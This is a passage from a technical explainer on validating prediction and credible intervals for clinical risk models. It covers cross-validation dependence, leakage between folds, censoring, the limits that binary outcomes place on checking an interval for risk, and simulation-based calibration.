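If every patient has an independent 95% chance of being a hit, the standard error of the measured coverage is

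$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{n}}$$

If true coverage is 95%, coverage measured on 500 patients has a standard error of 0.97 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.9 points. If those patients are split into five folds of 100, the margin for each fold is ±4.3 points, so coverage in individual folds can be expected to range from about 91% to 99%.

Small samples also let poor intervals pass. If the true coverage is 90%, a check on 100 patients will show 93% or more about one time in five. Measuring 95% coverage to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 patients.

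These margins are too small if hits and misses cluster. When a hospital discharges patients unusually late and the model does not know it, many of that hospital's patients will be misses together. If each hospital contributes $m$ patients and the correlation between the hits of two patients at the same hospital is $\rho$, the variance of the measured coverage grows by a factor known as the design effect:

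$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 50 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The 500 patients then provide as much information about coverage as 145 independent ones. The result depends heavily on how many hospitals they came from:

| Source of the 500 patients | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients | Margin around 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hospitals, 1 patient each | 1.00 | 500 | ±1.9 points |
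| 100 hospitals, 5 each | 1.20 | 417 | ±2.1 points |
| 10 hospitals, 50 each | 3.45 | 145 | ±3.5 points |
| 2 hospitals, 250 each | 13.45 | 37 | ±7.0 points |

Recruiting more patients at the same ten hospitals would help only a little, because the equivalent number of independent patients cannot exceed 10/0.05, or 200. Even a correlation of 0.05 means true coverage varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points.

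In the hospital-stay study, hospitals accounted for 12.5% of the variance in stays and regions for 40.8%. A model that adjusts for both can leave the hits much less correlated than the stays, so the developer has to estimate the correlation between hits from the held-out results.

### Why folds are not independent repetitions

The five temporary models learn from largely the same patients, so the folds should not be treated as five independent experiments when calculating a standard error from the spread of their results. *Rademacher upper bounds for cross-validation errors with an application to the lasso* (2020) points out that any two training sets in $K$-fold cross-validation share a proportion $(K-2)/(K-1)$ of their data. That is 300 of the 400 training patients with five folds of 100, and eight ninths with ten folds. Each patient also helps to train four of the five models and to test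 the remaining one.

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated 90 observations with 1,000 possible predictors and used cross-validation to put 90% confidence intervals around a model's error rate. The usual formula, which treats the held-out errors as independent, gave intervals that missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of 10%. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve 90% coverage. This is an extreme case because there are far more predictors than observations, and the formula should work much better for a model with eight coefficients and 500 patients.

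The other consequence applies even to simple models. Bates and colleagues proved that, in ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many hypothetical datasets better than it estimates the error of the developer's actual model. Their proof is about squared error, but something similar happens with coverage. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a known centre, and the developer only has to estimate its spread. With 500 patients, the estimate is typically off by about 3%, which puts the final model's true coverage about 0.7 points above or below 95%. Cross-validation cannot detect this difference. If the 500 patients happen to vary more than the population, the temporary models also estimate a larger spread and produce wider intervals, so about 95% of held-out results still fall inside. New patients will vary less, so more than 95% of their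 results will fall inside the final model's intervals.

In this example, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.65 percentage points across datasets, less than the 0.97 points for independent hits. The final model's true coverage varies separately, with a standard deviation of about 0.72 points. The difference between the two therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.97 points, the same as for independent hits, so ±1.9 points remains a fair margin for that difference.

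The reduced variation does affect formal tests of the PIT histogram. Tesso and Vehtari show that tests that assume independent PIT values reject too rarely, so they can pass a badly calibrated model. The dependence between values grows with the ratio of the model's effective number of parameters to the number of patients. It is weak for a model with eight coefficients and 500 patients, but can be strong for one with hundreds of parameters. Their alternative test calculates a p-value at each point of the distribution and combines these p-values using a method that allows for dependence.

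In the hospital-stay study, most of the variation in the Bayesian intervals' coverage between folds probably came from differences between the five fitted models. Each fold contained about 12,300 admissions. At 95% coverage, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.2 points between folds of that size, and the conformal intervals' coverage varied by that amount. The Bayesian intervals' coverage ranged from about 11% to 17%. At those levels, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, but the actual standard deviation was 2.1 points.

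No general formula corrects for the overlap. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026), a theoretical paper, says that the dependence between folds is hard to characterize and that there is still no principled way to choose the number of folds.

### Information that leaks between folds

In step 2, the developer must repeat every part of model building without the held-out fold. In *An interpretable semiparametric Bayesian machine learning model for high-dimensional circulating epigenetic signatures* (2026), Bhandari, Chiu and colleagues are unusually open about a case in which this did not happen. They looked for chemical marks on DNA in the blood that distinguish people with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, from people without it. They had measurements of 14,147 genes in 869 people and set 369 aside for a final test.

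Bhandari and colleagues tested each gene for an association with the disease in the remaining 500 people, which left 8,974 genes, and then kept the 115 with the strongest associations. They formed five folds after this selection, so they had already used data from the people in each held-out fold to choose the genes. They call their cross-validated results "optimistic" for this reason and base their assessment on the 369 people whose data they did not use in the selection.

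The size of the effect is less clear than its cause. The researchers' main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. It ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 across the five folds and was 0.96 in the final test. These figures are hard to compare because the researchers had pooled two studies, one of which contributed only people with myeloma, so knowing which study a person came from already helped predict whether they had the disease. When they repeated the analysis within the other study, the AUC fell from 0.90 in cross-validation to 0.85 in the final test. That drop is in the expected direction, but the test included only 76 people, and the 95% confidence interval for a closely related estimate, 0.77 to 0.95, includes 0.90.

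The myeloma study did not measure interval coverage, but the same leak would distort it. Genes chosen with the help of held-out patients predict those patients' results better than they would predict new patients' results. The model therefore underestimates its noise and produces intervals that are too narrow for new patients but still contain the held-out results. If the leak makes errors look 20% smaller than they will be for new patients, intervals that cover 95% of held-out results will cover about 88% of new patients' results.

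Processing that ignores outcomes usually does much less harm. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues, for instance, filled in the missing 2% of values with means or medians. Doing this before splitting the data has little effect, because one patient hardly changes an average over tens of thousands. Choosing among many candidate models by their cross-validated results is riskier, because the best result may be partly due to luck. Vehtari notes that an outer layer of cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection in each fold, can estimate this bias but does not remove it.

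Information also leaks when the same patient appears in two folds. A patient admitted three times may have two admissions in the training data and one in the test fold. A flexible model can learn the patient's combination of age, diagnoses and test results and predict the length of the third stay from the other two. Suppose the lengths of a patient's stays vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 3 days, and the averages of similar patients vary with a standard deviation of 4 days. Prediction errors can then be about 3 days for returning patients but will be about 5 days for new ones. Intervals wide enough to contain 95% of returning patients' stays would contain only about 76% of new patients' stays.

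The remedy is to assign folds by patient rather than by admission. Hong (2026), in *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds*, predicted cancer survival from microscope images and kept all of a patient's slides in the same part of the data. *Cross-validation for hierarchical models* shows how to form such grouped folds in software. Vehtari's general advice is to choose what to leave out according to the prediction task. Leaving out single admissions can be right if the model will predict later stays of patients already in its training data, and leaving out whole hospitals is closer to predicting for a new hospital.

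### Intervals tuned to reach 95%

Developers can also obtain 95% coverage on validation data by adjusting the width of the intervals. Yi and Bessa (2026) report doing this in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, which compares several kinds of neural network on non-medical data. For each method, they found a constant that adjusted the predicted variance so that the intervals contained 95% of the validation results. They then measured coverage on separate test data, found it close to 0.95 for nearly all methods, and interpreted this as "indicating well-calibrated predictive intervals".

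Adjusting the variances by a constant guaranteed 95% coverage on the validation data, so that figure is no evidence about any of the methods. The test results are a real check, and one method failed it badly on a dataset about concrete, where only about 10% of results fell inside its intervals. But a good test result shows only that the constant worked on fresh data from the same source, not that the network's own variance was right before the adjustment. Yi and Bessa left the variances unadjusted on a simulated dataset with known noise to see each model's raw behaviour.

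Rescaling can bring almost any interval to the target coverage. In the hospital-stay study, the hybrid method in effect multiplied the width of the Bayesian intervals by about 21 on average, which raised coverage from 14.1% to 94.3%. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues set the multiplier on one part of the data and measured coverage on another, so the 94.3% is a fair measure of the hybrid intervals' coverage, but it would be poor evidence for the original intervals. A developer who rescales intervals should therefore report coverage before and after, and use different patients for the scaling and the test.

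Tuning can be less obvious when a developer chooses a setting for another purpose but requires coverage to meet a target. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026), which proposes intervals for two-stage clinical decisions, compared several values of a scaling parameter. It selected 0.7 because this made the intervals most responsive to each patient's uncertainty while keeping coverage at 80.1%, against a target of 80%. Coverage fell below the target at values from 0.9 to 1.0. If the same patients were used to choose the value and to measure its coverage, coverage may well be lower in new patients, because the chosen value only just met the target. A difference of 0.1 points is also far too small to measure in most clinical studies, since estimating 80% coverage that precisely would take about 600,000 independent patients.

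### Patients whose outcome is not yet known

Some outcomes take years to occur, and follow-up often ends first. If a patient leaves a study alive after 200 days, we know only that the survival time is longer than 200 days. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and it makes hits harder to count.

Hong's study used lower bounds, where each patient is predicted to survive at least $L$ days with 90% probability. If 100 patients have such bounds, 80 might still be alive and under observation when they reach their bound, while 8 die before it and 12 leave the study before it. The 80 are hits, the 8 are misses, and the 12 could be either, so the true number of hits lies between 80 and 92. Counting only the observed hits gives 80%, which would make sound bounds look faulty.

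Hong corrected for this by giving more weight to the hits that remained under observation:

$$\hat C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{Y_i \ge L_i\}}{\hat G(L_i)}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the time to death or the end of follow-up, whichever comes first, and $\hat G(L_i)$ is the estimated probability that follow-up lasts at least until the bound. If that probability is 0.88 for everyone in the example, the estimate is 80/88, or 90.9%.

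The correction depends on the estimate $\hat G$. Hong used one follow-up curve for all patients in a cohort, which would be wrong if sicker patients were more likely to leave. In small or heavily censored groups, the formula can produce coverage estimates above 100%, as it did for two external groups, one with lung cancer (101.2%) and one with endometrial cancer (101.4%). Hong therefore also tested the method on partly simulated data with known survival times, where coverage was 91.3% against the 90% target.

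Ignoring censoring when setting the bounds also makes them less informative. In a group with kidney cancer, treating every end of follow-up as a death gave safe bounds, but the typical lower bound was only 135 days, compared with 313 days for the method that allowed for censoring.

With two-sided intervals, the simple count can be wrong in either direction. A patient who leaves the study before the lower end may die within the interval, and one who leaves partway through the interval may survive beyond the upper end. The developer can be certain of a hit only if the patient is known to have died inside the interval. A miss is certain if the patient died before the lower end or was still under observation after the upper end.

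### What a clean result establishes

Suppose every patient has a complete record and belongs to one fold, each temporary model repeats the whole selection process, and nobody has adjusted the interval widths. Suppose also that the PIT histogram is flat and 475 of the 500 intervals contain the patient's actual stay. The developer can then expect the same procedure to produce intervals that contain about 95% of new patients' stays, provided that those patients come from the same source in the same way. The margin is about ±1.9 percentage points if the hits are independent, or ±3.5 in the example with ten hospitals. The wider margin also assumes that the new patients come from a similar mix of hospitals.

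This conclusion does not require the logistic or lognormal formula to be true, because the developer has counted actual results. Vehtari explains that exchangeability is sufficient, so the patients do not have to be independent. Exchangeability means that the order of the patients, old and new, carries no information about their data. The current patients have to be representative of future ones in both their characteristics and their outcomes.

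The 95% is an average over those patients, and it describes intervals for lengths of stay that the developer could observe. Sam's interval is for a risk, so step 6 could compare it only with whether Sam survived.

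## Why yes-or-no outcomes cannot verify an interval for risk

Suppose a model gives a patient a 95% credible interval of 0.2 to 0.4 for the risk of dying within a year. The developer records a 1 if the patient dies in that year and a 0 if the patient survives. Neither number lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A developer who counted how often such intervals contained the recorded outcome would therefore measure 0% coverage, even if every interval contained the patient's true risk.

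A predictive set, which lists the outcomes that are probable enough under the model, can have 100% coverage even when the predicted risk is wrong. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.3, about 1,200 of 4,000 simulated outcomes are deaths (coded 1) and the rest are survivals (coded 0). The 2.5th percentile is therefore 0 and the 97.5th is 1, so the set {0, 1} contains every possible outcome. Its coverage is 100% whether the patient's true risk is 0.3 or 0.9.

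When an outcome is rare, the count can come close to 95% for equally poor reasons. If 3% of patients die, a developer who predicts {0} for everyone gets 97% coverage without using any patient's characteristics. Rounding can do something similar to an interval for risk. Sam's interval, 0.015 to 0.086, contains neither possible outcome, but if the developer rounded the lower end down to 0, it would contain the outcome of every survivor. Among patients whose true risk was 0.042, measured coverage would rise from 0% to about 96%. An interval from 0 to 0.001 would have the same coverage, even though it excludes the true risk.

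Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, define the two targets separately. If $\pi(X)$ is the true risk of a patient with characteristics $X$, and $Y$ is the outcome, then an interval $C$ for the risk and a predictive set $S$ have to satisfy different conditions:

$$P\{\pi(X)\in C(X)\}\ge 0.95 \qquad\qquad P\{Y\in S(X)\}\ge 0.95$$

If every patient's risk is exactly 0.5, someone who knew this could give a zero-width interval for it. A 95% predictive set would still have to be {0, 1} for at least 90% of patients, because a set with only one outcome is wrong half the time and at most 5% of sets may be wrong.

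Developers can check the condition on the right by counting. The condition on the left involves $\pi(X)$, which nobody observes. Li and Engelhard (2026) conclude in *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* that developers generally cannot check this condition directly outside simulation.

### Two populations with the same data

Even a large set of outcomes cannot verify the intervals indirectly. In two hypothetical populations, 30% of patients die. In the uniform population, every patient has a true risk of 0.3. In the split population, 30% of patients have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. The combinations of characteristics that carry a risk of 1 were chosen at random, so they follow no pattern.

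A developer now draws 500 patients, no two of whom have the same characteristics. In the uniform population, each patient dies with probability 0.3, independently of the others. In the split population, each patient has a 30% chance of being someone who is certain to die, again independently of the others. Any particular list of outcomes with 150 deaths has the same probability in both cases:

$$0.3^{150}\times0.7^{350}$$

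No analysis of these data can distinguish the two populations. Testing on held-out folds does not help, because the same is true of the held-out patients' data. An interval of 0.2 to 0.4 contains every patient's true risk in the uniform population and no patient's in the split one, so its coverage of the true risk could be 100% or 0% with the same validation results.

In the split population, the recorded characteristics identify which patients will die, but the pattern is too irregular to learn from 500 people. This differs from a population with a hidden cause of death. Suppose an unrecorded gene determines who dies, and 30% of patients carry it regardless of their recorded characteristics. Because true risk depends only on recorded characteristics, it is then 0.3 for everyone, as in the uniform population.

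Several papers reach the same conclusion with different arguments. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) points out that a forecaster who sees one outcome per person cannot infer that person's probability without unverifiable assumptions. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that no test on a finite dataset can verify that a non-random forecasting method is calibrated for each individual.

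### What an assumption adds

The split population is medically implausible because it allows a patient with a pulse of 100 to have a risk of 0 while an otherwise identical patient with a pulse of 101 is certain to die. If a developer assumes instead that similar patients have similar risks, the outcomes of patients like Sam provide evidence about Sam's risk.

Logistic regression makes a strong version of this assumption. The risk can change by at most a quarter of the change in the log-odds. If each extra year of age added 0.08 to the log-odds, a 62-year-old who otherwise matched Sam would have a risk at most 0.02 higher than Sam's. The formula also applies the same coefficients to everyone, so data from all 500 patients help to estimate Sam's risk.

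A developer could assume only that risk changes gradually, without choosing a formula, but would need far more data. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, compares typical errors under the two assumptions. With $d$ characteristics and $n$ patients, the error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ if the logistic formula is correct. If the developer assumes only a limit on how fast risk can change, and averages the outcomes of the most similar patients, the error is roughly proportional to $n^{-1/(2+d)}$. Halving the error takes four times as many patients with the logistic formula, but $2^9$, or 512, times as many with seven continuous measurements and no formula.

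The data can count against a particular assumption. If enough patients had very low blood pressure and they died much more often than a logistic model predicted, the developer would notice. But finer patterns involve fewer patients, and the finest involve only one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, illustrate this limit with two curves through the same data points. One is smooth, with outcomes scattered around it, and the other jumps up and down to follow almost every outcome. No finite sample can prove that the smooth curve is the true one, but medical knowledge makes it far more plausible. Sam's interval depends on that judgement as well as on the data.

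### Barber's two theorems

Could a method avoid such assumptions and still give useful intervals for risk? Suppose that a method uses $n$ patients to produce an interval $C(X_{n+1})$ for the next one, and that

$$P\{\pi(X_{n+1})\in C(X_{n+1})\}\ge 0.95 \quad\text{for every possible distribution}$$

This is a modest requirement, because it concerns average coverage and allows the method to fail for some kinds of patient. Barber proved that any such method must also cover the outcome itself:

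$$P\{Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\}\ge 0.95$$

The result applies when characteristics do not repeat, or more precisely when no exact combination of them has a positive probability.

The proof builds a version of the split population out of any other population:

1. Draw a list of, say, 25 million patients with their outcomes, and treat the list as a population in its own right.
2. Everyone on the list has different characteristics, so each person's true risk within the list is simply that person's outcome, 0 or 1.
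3. The method has to cover true risks in every population, including this one, so here it must cover 95% of outcomes.
4. Draw 501 patients from the list, 500 for development and one to predict. The chance of drawing anyone twice is at most about 0.5%, and without such a repeat the sample is just like one from the original population. The method must therefore cover at least 94.5% of outcomes there too.
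5. A longer list brings this figure as close to 95% as desired.

In the uniform population, 30% of patients die. To cover 95% of outcomes, the interval must contain 1 at least 83% of the time even if it always contains 0, since 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.83 is about 0.95. An interval that contains both 0 and 1 has a length of 1 and excludes no possible risk.

Barber's second theorem gives a minimum for the expected length. If everyone has the same risk $t$, no higher than 0.5, and the method may miss with probability $\alpha$ (below 0.5), the minimum is

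$$\ell(t,\alpha)=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{\alpha}{2t} & \text{if } \alpha<t\\[2mm] \dfrac{t}{2\alpha} & \text{if } t\le\alpha\end{cases}$$

For 95% intervals, $\alpha$ is 0.05. At a risk of 0.3 the minimum is 1 − 0.05/0.6, or about 0.92, and at a risk of 0.02 it is 0.02/0.1, or 0.20. The number of patients does not appear in the formula. A developer who assumed that everyone had the same risk could use the ordinary interval for a proportion, which keeps shrinking as the sample grows:

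| Risk shared by everyone | Width assuming equal risks, 500 patients | Same, 50,000 patients | Minimum average length without assumptions, any number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.009 | 0.95 |

The minimum average length is lower when the outcome is rare, because most outcomes are then 0 and an interval near 0 contains them. But at a risk of 0.02, the minimum is still ten times the risk. When risks differ between patients but all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the average length must be at least 0.75. Barber also constructed a method that produces intervals with an average length close to the minimum when an algorithm can estimate the risks accurately from large samples, so a sharper proof could not raise the minimum much.

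Sam's interval is 0.071 wide, much narrower than the 0.42 in the table for a population with a constant risk of 0.042. This does not contradict the theorem, because the interval's 95% probability depends on the logistic formula and the prior. Those assumptions make the interval narrow, and collecting more patients would not guarantee its coverage in every population.

### When characteristics repeat

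Hospitals record age, pulse and blood pressure in whole numbers, so two patients can have exactly the same characteristics. Sam's model has 14.4 million possible combinations, based on 60 ages, three heart attack locations, whether the patient had an earlier attack, four Killip classes, 100 blood pressures and 100 pulses. If all combinations were equally common, 500 patients would have less than a 1% chance of including a matching pair. The 40,830 patients in the whole GUSTO-I trial form about 834 million pairs, of which about 58 would match. Real patients would match more often because some combinations are more common than others.

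Matching pairs can separate populations that look identical when everyone is different. In the uniform population, two patients with the same characteristics often have different outcomes, whereas in the split population they never do. The table adds a third population in which half the patients have a risk of 0.1 and half a risk of 0.5:

| True risks | Both die | One dies | Neither dies | Average product of errors |
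|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.3 | 9% | 42% | 49% | 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.5 | 13% | 34% | 53% | 0.04 |
| 30% at 1, 70% at 0 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.21 |

The last column comes from multiplying the two prediction errors in each pair, assuming the model predicts 0.3 for everyone. The product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if both patients die, 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21 if one dies, and (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09 if neither does. Chance differences between outcomes and true risks cancel out on average, so the average product equals the average squared difference between the predicted and true risks.

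Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, use this idea to build intervals. They start with predictions from any algorithm, estimate the average squared error from patients who share the same characteristics, and widen all the intervals accordingly. They prove that the intervals can become arbitrarily narrow only if the number of combinations of characteristics needed to include most patients is well below $n^2$, which is 250,000 for a sample of 500. The method can therefore work even when most combinations never appear in the development data, but it measures average error, so it cannot identify which patients' predictions are wrong.

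The problem becomes easy when there are only a few combinations. A model with three yes-or-no characteristics has eight, and the developer can simply calculate the death rate $\hat\pi_k$ among the $n_k$ patients with each one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this interval has at least 95% coverage of the true risk with no assumption about how risk varies between combinations:

$$\hat\pi_k\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n_k}}$$

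With 100 patients the margin is ±0.136, and with 1,000 it is ±0.043. A developer can always create repeats by recording less detail, such as age in decades instead of exact age. The true risk is then the risk for a broader group, so a sound interval for that group may not contain the risk of people who match Sam exactly.

Another way to get repeats is to observe the same case several times. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) develops checks that use several outcomes for each case, but acknowledges that a health outcome occurs only once per patient.

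### What clinical validation checks

Clinicians routinely validate risk models against yes-or-no outcomes, and this verifies calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes four levels of it. At the lowest level, the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate. At the third, for example, 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. The highest level requires the correct risk for every combination of predictors, which Van Calster and colleagues call "a utopic goal".

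Checking calibration can reveal serious errors. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of two million UK patients that compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. The models ranked patients almost equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. At a risk threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110.

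But calibration concerns only the average risk among patients with similar predictions. Suppose a model predicts a 0.3 risk of death for 200 patients, of whom 100 have a true risk of 0.1 and 100 have a true risk of 0.5. About 10 patients in the first group and 50 in the second will die, or 30% overall. The model is perfectly calibrated for these patients, yet an interval of 0.2 to 0.4 would contain none of their true risks. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* also distinguishes the risk among people with given predictors from the risk among people with given predictions. A developer who knew what separated the two groups could detect the error by comparing their death rates.

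A standard calibration check also ignores the width of the intervals. A developer could halve every interval and get the same calibration curve. *Mortality prediction with adjuvant tamoxifen in breast cancer* reports a Bayesian model whose intervals for the risk of death had an average width of 0.23, and presents this width as a reflection of the model's precision. The model's calibration slope was 0.472, where the ideal is 1. A slope this low suggests that its predictions were much too extreme, a fault that interval width does not measure.

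Li and Engelhard propose a different test that uses the ends of the intervals. They check whether the interval for a patient who had the event lies entirely above the interval for a patient who did not. This tests how confidently and accurately a model ranks patients, but the ranking would stay the same even if every interval were twice as high as it should be.

Models that perform well across a population can still disagree widely about individuals. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer and applied them to the same 100 patients. Risk estimates for the same person varied widely, even among models that performed well overall. Larger samples considerably reduced the variation due to sampling, but variation due to modelling choices and population differences remained large. Stricter calibration tests rule out more models, but those that pass can still disagree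 about individuals. *On Individual Risk* (2014) shows that forecasts for an infinite sequence of people can still meet a strict calibration standard after any finite number of the forecasts are changed. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) likewise says that data do not uniquely determine individual probabilities.

### Which claims of 95% coverage make sense

Whether a claim of 95% coverage for a yes-or-no outcome makes sense depends on what the developer counted:

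| Claim | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| 95% of the credible intervals for risk contained the patient's outcome | Category error: the interval is for a risk, and the count is of outcomes |
| 95% of the predictive sets contained the patient's outcome | Meaningful for outcomes, but no test of an interval for risk |
| 95% of the intervals contained the event rate of a group | Meaningful for the group's average risk, if the check allows for sampling error |
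| 95% of the intervals contained the true risk of simulated patients | Meaningful for the simulated population |
| The interval contains this patient's risk with 95% probability | Meaningful as a belief under the model and prior, but not a measured coverage rate |

Yes-or-no outcomes are coded as 0 or 1, so credible intervals for risk that exclude both values cover 0% of outcomes. A developer who reports that such intervals covered 95% of outcomes has probably counted something else. The figure may come from predictive sets, which list possible outcomes. If so, the developer should also report how many of the sets were {0, 1}. If every predicted risk lies between 0.05 and 0.95, every 95% set must contain both outcomes, so coverage is automatically 100%.

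*PICPIs* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines an interval for groups that developers can check against outcomes. An interval of 0.2 to 0.4 qualifies if the underlying event rate among all patients with predictions in that range is also between 0.2 and 0.4. If the model predicted 0.3 for everyone, both the uniform and the split population would pass, as they should, because the claim is only about the group. Sampling error still matters when the group is small. If the true rate is 0.3, the observed rate among 100 patients falls between 0.28 and 0.32 only about 41% of the time, so a correct but narrow interval will often miss the observed rate.

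Simulated patients have known risks, so a developer can count how many intervals contain the true risk. *Bayesian Nonparametric Survival Regression with Time-Varying Covariates and Random Effects* (2026) checks intervals for patients' survival probabilities this way. In one of its simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true probability only 81% to 90% of the time.

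## Checks against simulated risks and grouped patients

Anyone who simulates patients has to decide where their true risks come from. If the risks come from the model's own prior and formula, correct 95% credible intervals will contain 95% of them on average. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, turned this fact into a test of software. For a logistic model with eight coefficients, it works like this:

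1. Draw eight coefficients from the prior. They give every patient a known risk.
2. Simulate an outcome for each of 500 patients from those risks.
3. Fit the model to the simulated outcomes, using the same prior and formula.
4. Record whether the 95% credible intervals contain the known values from step 1.
5. Repeat many times with new coefficients, and calculate the percentage of hits.

A small example shows why an exact calculation must pass. Suppose the prior allows two death rates, 0.1 and 0.3, with equal probability, and each simulated dataset has ten patients. Of 10,000 datasets, about 5,000 come from each rate. Exactly two patients die in about 969 of the datasets with a rate of 0.1 and in about 1,167 of those with a rate of 0.3. Among all the datasets with two deaths, 1,167 out of 2,136, or 55%, therefore came from the higher rate. Bayes' rule gives the same answer because it does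 the same sum:

$$P(0.3\mid 2\text{ deaths})=\frac{0.5\times0.2335}{0.5\times0.1937+0.5\times0.2335}=0.55$$

This works for any number of deaths, so a range with 95% posterior probability contains a parameter's true value in 95% of simulations. According to *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025), the same is true for anything that depends on the parameters, including a patient's risk.

The procedure uses no real patient's outcome, so a developer could run it before collecting any data. If coverage differs from 95% by more than chance would explain, either the code has a mistake or the software approximates the posterior badly. If coverage is 95%, the software probably works, but the logistic formula may still be wrong for heart attack patients. Cook and colleagues warn that their simulations "should not be confused with model-checking strategies".

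### What the software test can find

Cook and colleagues planted errors in their own programs to see whether the test would detect them. In a model of repeated blood measurements, they replaced the square of time with its cube. The test needed only twenty simulated datasets to detect this error, with a p-value of $7\times10^{-29}$.

The test can also measure how far an approximation falls short. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the posterior standard deviation in a simple model three times too small, so nominal 95% intervals would contain only about 49% of the true values. They used the simulations to choose a correction, which made the intervals 3.10 times as wide and brought coverage to 95.2%.

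Most developers now also record where each true value ranks among the posterior draws. Every rank should be equally common, so a histogram of the ranks checks intervals of every width at once, like the PIT histogram for outcomes. Talts et al. (2018) introduced this version, called simulation-based calibration, to correct the 2006 method, which assumed exact quantiles instead of ones estimated from a limited number of draws.

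Software that ignores the data and returns the prior would also pass the original test. Its 95% intervals would contain 95% of the values drawn from that prior, but they would be the same for every dataset and therefore useless to a doctor. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) detected this failure by also checking quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood.

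The 95% is an average over the prior, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that it need not hold for any single true value. With 20 patients and the Beta(2,2) prior, the credible interval contains a true death rate of 0.3 in about 94% of datasets. If the true rate is 0.02, coverage drops to 67%, because a single death moves the lower end of the interval up to 0.028. These failures matter a great deal to a developer studying a rare outcome, but they hardly affect the average because the prior gives rates below 0.02 a probability of only 0.1%.

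Coverage usually gets closer to the nominal level as the number of observations grows. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) found this when they tested credible bands for probabilities from TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data.

Drawing the true values from a posterior based on real data would concentrate the test on realistic risks. However, Cai and colleagues show that in a simple model even exact posteriors can fail this version of the test. The original test cannot be run with a flat prior, which spreads its probability evenly over an infinite range and so cannot be sampled.

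### Sadatsafavi and Riley's 4,500 models

Sadatsafavi and Riley ran a more demanding simulation, in which the true coefficients did not come from the priors under test, so good coverage was not guaranteed. They drew these coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, because a normal distribution would have given the ridge methods an unfair advantage.

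They varied four features, with three settings each, which gave 81 designs:

- **Events per predictor:** 2.5, 5 or 10 expected outcome events in the development data for each predictor in the fitted model
- **Size of the fitted model:** 5, 10 or 30 predictors
- **Size of the true model:** 5, 10 or 30 predictors
- **Outcome rate:** 5%, 15% or 30%

The development samples therefore ranged from about 42 patients to 6,000. Sam's model had 3.9 events per predictor. Sadatsafavi and Riley carried out 1,500 runs at each number of events per predictor, 4,500 in all. In each run, they fitted the models to a new sample and calculated the percentage of patients whose 95% credible interval contained the target risk. The table gives the mean of these percentages, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets:

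| Fitting method | 2.5 events per predictor | 5 events | 10 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 94.5% (6.8) | 94.4% (7.4) | 94.8% (6.6) |
| Jeffreys prior | 95.5% (5.9) | 94.7% (7.5) | 95.2% (6.2) |
| Log-F prior | 95.4% (5.8) | 94.9% (7.1) | 95.2% (6.2) |
| Approximate Bayesian ridge | 91.9% (13.0) | 91.7% (12.6) | 93.2% (10.4) |
| Full Bayesian ridge (MCMC) | 95.0% (7.7) | 94.1% (8.4) | 95.1% (6.8) |

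Sadatsafavi and Riley call the coverage acceptable for all the methods. The approximate ridge's coverage was two to three percentage points below 95%. That gap is too large to be chance, because each mean over 1,500 runs is accurate to within about 0.7 points. The full ridge came closer to 95%, so the approximation probably caused the shortfall.

Average coverage can also hide bias in one direction. With the flat prior and 2.5 events per predictor, 94.5% of the intervals contained their target risks, but only 41.5% of the target risks were below their posterior medians, instead of the expected 50%. The risk estimates therefore tended to be too low.

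### Why one model can do much worse than 95%

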